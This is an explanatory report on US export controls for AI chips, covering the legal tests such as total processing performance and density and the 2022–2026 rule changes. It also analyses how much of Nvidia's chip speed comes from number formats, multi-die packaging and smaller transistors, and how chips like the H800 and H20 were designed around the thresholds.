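# Export controls on AI chips when performance gains come from architecture and packaging

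## AI chips and the export controls on them

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of the multiplications and additions used in machine learning at the same time. Companies buy thousands of these chips to train AI models and run them for users. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for sales of the faster chips to China and has also restricted exports of the machines China could use to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, justifies them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance.

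For decades, the surest way to make a chip faster was to shrink its transistors, so countries without the machines that print small transistors fell behind. Much of the recent gain has come from putting several pieces of silicon in one package, shortening signal paths, speeding up memory, and linking many chips so they work as one. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has declared this approach its strategy and calls it tau scaling. How well the export controls work against such gains depends on details of both the hardware and the law.

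### How an AI chip is made

A transistor is an electrical switch. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip on sale since 2024 that US rules use as a reference point, has 80 billion of them. Groups of transistors form the circuits that multiply and add, so a chip with more transistors can do more arithmetic in parallel. Smaller transistors usually also use less energy per operation, which matters because a chip can shed only a limited amount of heat.

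The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with labels such as 7 nm and 5 nm that no longer describe a length on the chip. Newer nodes depend mostly on advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. A machine projects a pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch the pattern in and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193-nanometre light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print much finer patterns in a single exposure. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing one layer several times with slight offsets, but this takes more machine time and makes errors more likely.

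Each wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, holds many copies of the same circuit, which a saw cuts apart into dies. Standard lithography machines expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits a single die to 858 square millimetres. The H200's processor die is close to that limit, at about 814 square millimetres. Larger dies are also more likely to contain defects. In the simplest model, defects fall at random over the wafer, and the yield, meaning the share of dies that work, is Y = e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 44% of dies the size of the H200's would have no defects, compared with about 67% of dies half that size. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones.

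A package used to be little more than a protective case with electrical contacts. Advanced packaging connects several dies so densely that they behave almost like one chip, commonly by setting them side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A manufacturer can make two small dies, test each, discard the bad ones and join the good ones, which wastes less silicon than making one big die. The joined dies can also exceed the 858-square-millimetre cap on a single die.

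On the H200, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dies sit millimetres from the processor die. They hold 141 gigabytes and deliver 4.8 terabytes a second, so the processor can read a model that fills the memory at most about 34 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. A language model writing text for one user needs roughly one such read for each word or fragment of a word, so memory speed often limits how fast it writes. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so their owners spread them over many, sometimes tens of thousands for training. The chips then spend part of their time waiting for each other's results, and the length of the wait depends on the speed of the links between them.

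Few companies do every step of designing and making an AI chip. Nvidia designs the H200 with specialised software, and TSMC makes the processor die and packages it with memory from Korean and American companies. Other designers send their dies to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) for packaging. A server maker, often in another country, then builds the finished chips into servers.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

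BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which centre on a control list of sensitive goods, software and technology, each identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Chips above certain performance thresholds fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a seller needs a licence for a listed item depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. It may review them case by case on their merits or apply a "presumption of denial", which means the seller can expect a refusal. The strictest treatment applies to Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

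The Entity List instead names specific organisations, and sellers need a licence to send them goods that would otherwise move freely. In October 2023 BIS listed 13 entities, made up of two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries. Foundries that make chips for them, even foreign ones, need a BIS licence before delivery, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A listing has traditionally covered only the organisations it names. In September 2025 BIS tried to extend listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change during trade talks with China. In its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Miller & Chevalier expected the change to return in November 2026 unless the talks led to another suspension.

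US export controls matter for AI chips largely because they reach beyond goods shipped from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS claims authority over certain items made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Each rule covers only a particular combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses.

TSMC makes the H200, for example, in Taiwan with American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Those machines are products of US technology and major components of the factory, so the chip is legally a "direct product" of that technology. Its performance puts it under 3A090. Since January 2025 the rule for such chips has applied to all destinations, and BIS kept this worldwide scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The H200 is therefore subject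 to US law when it leaves the factory, and it remains so after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server (The National Law Review, 2026).

Not every sale that is subject to US law needs a licence. A German car maker can normally buy the H200 for its own use without one. A buyer in Shanghai needs a licence, and since November 2023 so does the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could buy the chip without a licence until 19 November 2026 but now needs one.

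The reach of these rules has surprised large companies. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering group Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two German subsidiaries had produced and that went to Huawei or its affiliates. Miller & Chevalier report that the subsidiaries' plants relied on chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that counted as direct products of US technology.

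### What each rule added

- October 2022. BIS created the entries for AI chips (3A090), for computers containing them (4A090) and for machines essential to making advanced chips (then 3B090). It wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for AI chips and one for supercomputers, and restricted the help that Americans may give to advanced chip production in China.

- October 2023. BIS (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds. As Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* puts it, one aim was to stop Nvidia and others from selling products engineered to fall just below the old ones. The licence requirement now covered about 40 countries, by the count in The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China wherever they operate. The companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*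 (2023), added more chipmaking machines.

- December 2024. BIS brought HBM under control as paragraph c of 3A090 and added further machines. New foreign direct product rules reached machines made abroad, including some that contain chips which could not exist without US technology. BIS also made clear that a software key, the code that unlocks or renews a licensed program, carries the same restrictions as the program. This affects chip design software in particular.

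- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A second rule, published a day after the first, stayed in force: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make on their customers.

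- January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples on US soil. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 on its way from Taiwan to Shanghai has to travel through America to qualify. Reuters, citing data released by a House committee, reports approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval does not mean that the chips arrived.

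- November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. (Its text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.) It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where buyers need a licence, with an exemption for American companies there, tightened the conditions for foundries and packaging companies, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

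The restrictions on chipmaking machines depend on two allies, the Netherlands and Japan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed Dutch licences to export its more capable DUV machines. Japan has ASML's two lithography competitors, Nikon and Canon, and Tokyo Electron, a major supplier of coating, etching and deposition equipment. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. BIS exempted both countries from its December 2024 licence requirements for foreign-made machines, in effect trusting them to run their own controls.

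### What keeping pace means

The question is how much gains from architecture and packaging increase the computing power that Chinese companies can buy, make or rent, and which control limits each of the three. The answers can differ because the controls act on different things.

Chip controls apply to finished products when they are sold. BIS compares a chip's rated performance with a threshold. Better packaging that raises the rating moves the chip towards the threshold, just as smaller transistors would. If packaging improves something the rating leaves out, the gain is not controlled unless BIS sets a separate limit, as it did for memory bandwidth in January 2026. For these controls, keeping pace means that the best chip a Chinese buyer can lawfully import stays close to the best one on sale in the United States. The thresholds do not limit the chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese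 foundry makes for customers in China, although BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US rules.

Export controls on chipmaking tools limit how small a Chinese foundry can make its transistors and how many good dies it can produce, but not what a designer does with those dies. A company that gets more performance from the same transistors by stacking or linking dies keeps the whole gain, as long as it can obtain the equipment for that work. Keeping pace then depends on total output, which is performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips Chinese factories can make in a year, at a price and power consumption that buyers will accept.

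The newest controls cover the use of chips through remote access. Until November 2026, an Nvidia chip could sit lawfully in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen used it remotely, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* describes. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside the EAR, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording already covered chips for data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America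 the edge over China in AI*. Whether access controls keep pace therefore depends on the total computing power that Chinese companies can use, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are. Chinese customers get Nvidia's improvements in packaging and memory as soon as a cloud provider installs them, if the provider has a licence or ignores the remote access rule.

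## Where gains in AI chip performance come from

Controls on lithography machines limit the speed of a country's chips to the extent that faster chips need smaller transistors. Nvidia's products are the best test of how much chip speed still depends on transistor size, because the company publishes specifications for each generation and its chips do more AI work than any other company's.

### Growth since 2007

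In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) gathered the specifications of 102 data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. GPUs are processors that engineers first built to draw images and later adapted to AI. The researchers fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each measure, where t is the year, both for all 102 chips and for the fastest chip of each year. The fitted β gives an annual growth rate of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2/β.

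| Annual growth | All 102 chips | Fastest chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 69% |
| Speed, 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 58% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |
| Rated power | 5% | 9% |

At 62% a year, speed doubles every 1.4 years. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, implies growth of 41% a year. Power grew so much more slowly than speed that the energy per 16-bit operation must have fallen by about a third each year.

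The speeds are theoretical peaks, which assume a clock rate that a chip can hold only for short periods. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the data use 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. Part of the growth in 16-bit speed therefore comes from the switch to shorter numbers. Prices are the weakest data because Nvidia rarely publishes them, and they are available for only 68 chips in the dataset.

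They also recorded die sizes but fitted no trend to them. Tirumala and Wong (2024), of Nvidia, list 815 square millimetres for the company's main AI chip of 2017, 826 for its 2020 successor and 814 for the H100 of 2022. Die area therefore barely changed over those five years, staying just below the lithography limit. The total die area per chip then doubled in 2024, when Nvidia put two dies in one package.

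Other estimates of progress differ widely. Nvidia's estimate, known as Huang's law after the company's chief executive, is a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year, but it compares 16-bit arithmetic on the first chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the last. Epoch AI, a research group, found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year across 170 devices from several makers. Del Sozzo and colleagues think their figure better describes what most AI companies buy. None of the three estimates separates the causes of the growth.

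### The factors that multiply

A chip's peak speed is a product of four things:

speed = d × A × u × f

Here d is the number of transistors per square millimetre, A is the area of processor silicon in the package, u is the average number of operations per transistor per clock tick, and f is the number of clock ticks per second. Finer lithography raises d, and a second die doubles A. Shorter number formats and specialised circuits raise u.

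The formula leaves out memory because memory limits how much of the peak a program can use, not the peak itself. A program that does I operations for each byte it fetches runs no faster than B × I, where B is the memory bandwidth. A model generating text for one user does only about two operations per byte it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Serving many users at once raises I, which lets the program use more of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

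AI chips can gain performance by using numbers with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16, but AI models tolerate this loss of precision fairly well. Multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving their length cuts the work to roughly a quarter. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a 32-bit multiplication on an old 45 nm process takes 3.7 picojoules and a circuit of 7,700 square micrometres, while a 16-bit one takes 1.1 picojoules and 1,640 square micrometres. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and bandwidth.

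If a number format is too coarse, the model makes more mistakes. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, each group of 16 values shares a scaling factor, which lets the format fit both large and small numbers. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that after conversion from 8 to 4 bits, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 84 rather than 85 on one knowledge test and 91 rather than 89 on a mathematics test. Peak speed when running models was 3.0 times that of 8-bit numbers on the same hardware. Nvidia separately reports a 1.9-fold gain over 8 bits for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. These results come from the company's own tests. In another Nvidia comparison, training with a rival 4-bit format, MXFP4, took 36% more text to reach the same error, which cancels part of the gain.

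Specialised circuits save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. By Dally's figures, a processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its inputs. A single multiply-and-add uses only 1.5, so about 95% of the energy goes on overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that multiply two small matrices with one instruction. That instruction uses 110 picojoules to perform 128 operations, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

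### Nvidia's account of its thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a decade of gains in the company's chips. The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations a second and the H100 performed 4,000 trillion, a 1,000-fold increase. Dally attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing processes and 2 to sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. The H100 can do this only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and without it the gain is 500-fold.

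The split between precision and architecture depends on how the gain from precision is counted. The Next Platform, reporting Dally's numbers, credits precision with a factor of 4 and architecture with 100. It counted the drop from 32 to 8 bits as a fourfold reduction in bits, while Dally counted the sixteenfold saving in multiplication. Its factor of 100 is the product of Dally's 12.5 for instructions, his 2 for sparsity and the remaining 4 from precision.

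Dally's factor for process probably understates what smaller transistors contributed. In a later talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said he had estimated it from performance per watt, which captures the energy saved per operation but not the room that smaller transistors made for extra circuits. A 28 nm chip of the same size would have had much less room for the matrix units that accounted for the factor of 12.5.

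By November 2024 the total gain in GPU performance had reached 5,000-fold over twelve years. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) raised the factor for number formats to 32, after the move to 4 bits, and the factor for process technology to 3. The factor for complex instructions stayed at 12.5, with little left to gain because he put the remaining overhead at about 11%. He also added a factor of 2 for die size, because Nvidia now counts two dies as one GPU, and said of this that "we kind of cheated a little bit". Efficiency had improved only 1,250-fold, so the newest chip drew about four times as much power as the first.

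### Two generations compared

Published specifications for Nvidia's H100, its Blackwell-generation successor (the B200) and the newer Rubin show how the mix of sources behind performance gains has changed. The H100 and B200 figures come from Dally's slides and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specification page, and its transistor count comes from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Speeds are in quadrillions of operations a second and exclude the doubling for sparsity. The B200's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, the usual ratio.

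| | H100 | B200 | Rubin | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2× | 1× |
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 336 | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 16-bit speed | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 8-bit speed | 2 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| 4-bit speed | none | 10 | 35 | new | 3.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.4 | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4× | 2.4× |

The B200 has two dies where the H100 has one, and each holds about 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100's die. The total is therefore about 2.6 times as many transistors, almost the same as the gain in peak 8-bit speed, so clock speed and circuit design added no visible gain to the peak. Four-bit arithmetic doubled the peak again, to five times the H100's highest speed.

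Nvidia raised Blackwell's performance by packaging two dies together. It could not use TSMC's 3 nm process, according to The Next Platform, and stayed on a refined version of the 4 nm one. TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* expected two dies of that size to mean twice the price, and Readly (2024) puts the cost at more than twice the H100's. Since 8-bit speed rose 2.5 times, a dollar buys at most 1.25 times as much of it. Energy efficiency improved more, because rated power rose only from 700 to 1,000 watts. Design changes must have supplied much of that saving, as the process had hardly changed.

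Part of Rubin's gain again came from smaller transistors. Like the B200, Rubin has two dies near the size limit, but Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that TSMC makes them on its 3 nm process. They hold about 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200's, and 16-bit speed also rose 1.6 times. The 8-bit and 4-bit speeds rose 3.5 times, more than twice what the extra transistors explain, presumably because Nvidia gave a larger share of the chip to short-number circuits. (The table gives training speeds, whereas the 50 quadrillion operations per second that Nvidia advertises is for running models.) Memory bandwidth did not keep up with 8-bit speed, so a program now has to do about 910 operations per byte fetched to keep the 8-bit circuits busy, up from 590 on the H100.

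Over a longer period, transistor shrinking looks slow. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had 54.2 billion transistors on one die, and a Rubin die has 168 billion. That is growth of about 21% a year, half the pace of Moore's law. Transistors per package grew 36% a year because Rubin has a second die.

### Why smaller transistors still matter

The largest gains in AI chip performance over the past decade came from sources other than shrinking transistors, but they are hard to repeat. A two-bit number can take only four values, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter. They also doubt that the growth rates they measured will last. Dally was more hopeful in 2024, when he expected roughly another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement.

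Smaller transistors use less energy because switching each one moves less electrical charge, so a chip can do more operations per second within the same heat limit. Dally estimates that moving from 28 nm to 4 nm processes cut switching energy to a third. Without that reduction, the B200 would need about 3,000 watts to run at its present speed.

The second benefit is that transistors can cost less. The cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working dies. Rubin's dies fit 1.6 times as many transistors into about the same area, so each transistor is cheaper as long as the wafer price rises by a smaller factor. Foundries charge more for each new process, which reduces the saving and may at times eliminate it.

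A more advanced manufacturing process also increases the gains from packaging, because it fits more transistors on each added die. A designer limited to the 7 nm generation, which TSMC used for the A100, would need six dies of the A100's size to match the transistor count of one Rubin package. Each operation would also use more energy, so the package would need more cooling or have to run more slowly.

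### Which gains need restricted tools

Chips can support shorter number formats without being made on restricted manufacturing equipment. The standard behind MXFP4 is public, and a designer can build the circuits for it on an old process. Matrix circuits don't need restricted equipment either, and competitors have adopted them quickly. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD added its own in 2020 and Intel in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic. Both kinds of circuit still require design software, which the United States partly restricts, and a foundry willing to make the chip.

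Putting more dies in a package takes equipment for placing and connecting them, but it does not need EUV because the connections are far coarser than transistors. A package with two dies uses twice as much silicon, so a foundry with a fixed number of wafers can make only half as many packages. Each package is twice as fast, but the foundry's total output of computing power stays the same. That output rises if designers also make the dies smaller, because a larger share of them work. xpu.pub, an analyst's site, estimates that if 45% of Blackwell's 860-square-millimetre dies work, halving their size would raise the share to 64%. Logic stacking, which puts one layer of circuits on top of another, also uses extra wafers, but it shortens the signal paths.

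Of these factors, lithography controls limit density most directly. Clock speed and power depend partly on the same processes and partly on design and cooling. Memory bandwidth depends on HBM, which BIS has controlled since December 2024.

A Chinese foundry that cannot improve its process can still produce much more computing power per wafer if its customers adopt short number formats and matrix circuits. Those customers can make this gain only once, and Nvidia's chips already use both. After Chinese designers catch up, the remaining difference per wafer comes mainly from transistor density, energy use and yield.

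Number formats affect the size of the performance gap between Nvidia's best chips and those Chinese companies can import. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, had 23.6 times the rated performance of the best one exportable to China under that year's rules. The decision to allow sales of the H200 cut this to 3.54 times. The rating multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, and uses whichever format scores highest. The B300 scores highest with 4-bit arithmetic, which it runs at 14 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 4.5 quadrillion at 8 bits. If both chips used 8-bit numbers, the B300 would have about 2.3 times the H200's performance.

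## How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how much arithmetic it can do per second, and its performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. These two numbers, and whether the chip is meant for data centres, determine whether it falls under 3A090. Memory speed does not count, and since 2023 neither does the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia has designed several products for China that fall just outside the thresholds, and each time BIS has changed what it measures.

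### TPP and performance density

In the text of 3A090 that BIS published in February 2025, the formula for speed is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

One MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the work in running an AI model. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets. In practice, multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives the TPP. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which give a TPP of 4,800.

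The notes to the entry rule out some obvious ways of understating a chip's TPP. If a chip handles several number formats, the seller must use the one with the highest TPP. An operation on a 4-bit number and a 16-bit number counts as 16-bit. The speed is the theoretical peak, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the maker claims in its brochures. Sparsity does not raise the rating, so the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for the H100 don't count.

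Short number formats can still raise TPP. Rubin does 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 64,000, and 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits, for a TPP of 140,000. BIS would use the higher number. The H100 does only twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same in both formats.

TPP counts all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so a package with two identical processor dies has twice the TPP of one die. According to the *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the rules have treated multi-die chips, and boards carrying several chips, this way since the original version of October 2022. A designer therefore gains nothing under the rules by splitting a processor into smaller dies and joining them in one package.

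The formula for density is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

BIS's definition of applicable die area "includes all die area of logic dies" made on a process with "a non-planar transistor architecture". In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel in the surface of the silicon. Since roughly the 16 nm and 14 nm generations, foundries have built the channel as an upright fin, which is non-planar. Memory dies do not count, nor do logic dies made on older planar processes such as 28 nm. A chip made entirely at 28 nm has no applicable area to divide its TPP by, so in practice only the TPP itself can bring it under 3A090.

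Paragraph a of 3A090 covers the more powerful chips and paragraph b the less powerful ones. The limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres are as follows.

| TPP | Outside both paragraphs | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | at any density | | |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | density under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
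| 4,800 or more | | | at any density |

Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0, just above both limits in paragraph a. For chips in paragraph b, sellers can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. According to CSET, they then need either an expedited licence or none, depending on the country and the buyer.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together did the same work. To keep density low, a designer has to spread a chip's performance over more silicon. A single die cannot exceed 858 square millimetres, so at a density of 1.6 its TPP can be at most 1,373. To stay outside 3A090, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more therefore needs at least 1,500 square millimetres of counted silicon, which requires at least two dies.

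The density limit does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A tenth of an H100, on about 81 square millimetres, would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside both paragraphs, although it would have the same performance density as the H100. Ten of them in one package would count as one chip and fall under paragraph a, but ten in separate packages would not. The buyer would have to pay for ten packages, give each its own memory, and link them. Such chips would still fall under a lesser entry, 3A991.p, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists for circuits that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more, but its licence requirements are much narrower.

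### Four chips on the scale

The H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more memory, and the H20 is a version that Nvidia made for China in response to the 2023 thresholds. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, joins two processor dies in one package. Speeds and bandwidths below are the makers' published peaks. Huawei does not publish its die sizes, so the Ascend's area and density come from outside estimates.

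| | H100 | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 990 | 148 | 990 | 800 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15,800 | 12,800 |
| Applicable die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 814 | about 1,330 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 | about 9.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Place in 3A090 | a | outside | a | a |

The H100's 990 trillion operations are 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4, more than three times the limit in paragraph a. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, under the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit for chips in its range. The H20 was the best exportable chip that Del Sozzo and colleagues compared with the B300.

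Nvidia lowered the H20's performance density by using more silicon than its TPP required. At the H100's density, the H20's TPP of 2,368 would fit on about 122 square millimetres. The H20 uses 814, or 6.7 times as much silicon per unit of TPP. Each H20 takes up as much of a TSMC wafer as an H100.

The Ascend 910C would need a US licence if it were exported from the United States to China, because any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph a, regardless of its density. It has about four-fifths of the H200's rated speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. The difference indicates how much Chinese companies gain by importing the H200 instead.

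### From the A800 to the H20

BIS set its first test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two limits. It had to have a total processing performance (TPP, as the measure is now called) of at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting transfers to memory. The A100 met both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

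Nvidia's A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and its H800 of 2023 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. The A800 kept all of the A100's 16-bit arithmetic, although Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* describes the A800 series as having a fraction of the A100's power. The H800 had more than three times the TPP limit, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because its total transfer rate stayed under the limit of 600, even with the ordinary connection to the server, which adds at most 128 gigabytes a second.

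Intel did the same, releasing a reduced version of its Gaudi 2 chip, according to Tech Policy Press. Chinese designers who had their chips made abroad faced the same test. Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed To Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022) reported within weeks that some were slowing their products to pass it.

Slower links between chips lengthen training spread across many chips but don't affect work that fits on one chip. Programmers can recover some of the lost time by having the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

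In October 2023 BIS replaced the old test with paragraphs a and b. It had consulted its technical advisory committees on the new limits and received 43 public comments on the 2022 chip controls. One commenter said that only a small group of experts could understand the first rule. BIS disagreed, but said it had changed 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations. Without the link criterion, the rule covered both the A800 and the H800, because each has a TPP above 4,800.

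Nvidia's next design, the H20, has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, a much deeper cut than the one in the H800, but its links are back at 900 gigabytes a second and its memory is faster than the H100's. At 8 bits, the H20 does at most 74 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, compared with about 590 on the H100. Memory speed limits how fast a chip generates text for one user, so the H20 should be about a fifth faster than the H100 at that job. Training and reading long prompts depend more on arithmetic speed, and the H20 can be up to 6.7 times slower at them.

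Nvidia also changed a gaming card for China. 3A090 does not cover chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800, whatever their density. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300. The version Nvidia released for China, the RTX 4090 D, has 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it had received a letter from the US government requiring a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, but the letter showed that the government was dissatisfied with them, because a chip that passed both tests could still be too good at running models. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July it said that the government had promised to grant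 licences.

### The ceiling of January 2026

The memory limit became a published number in January 2026. To qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced that month, a chip needs a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 gigabytes a second. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit it. The H200 is at about three-quarters of each limit. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, exceeds both. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China and that the administration never agreed.

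Under this rule, companies no longer gain by designing a special chip for China. BIS caps a chip's exports at half of its American sales, measured in total TPP since launch, so a chip with no American customers has an allowance of zero. According to BIS's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The applicant has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch, and the testing laboratory checks its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link bandwidth against the application, though only TPP and memory bandwidth have ceilings. The government now also counts exports in TPP. Applicants must state the combined TPP of what they want to ship, according to the version of the licensing rules that CustomsMobile last checked on 26 August 2026.

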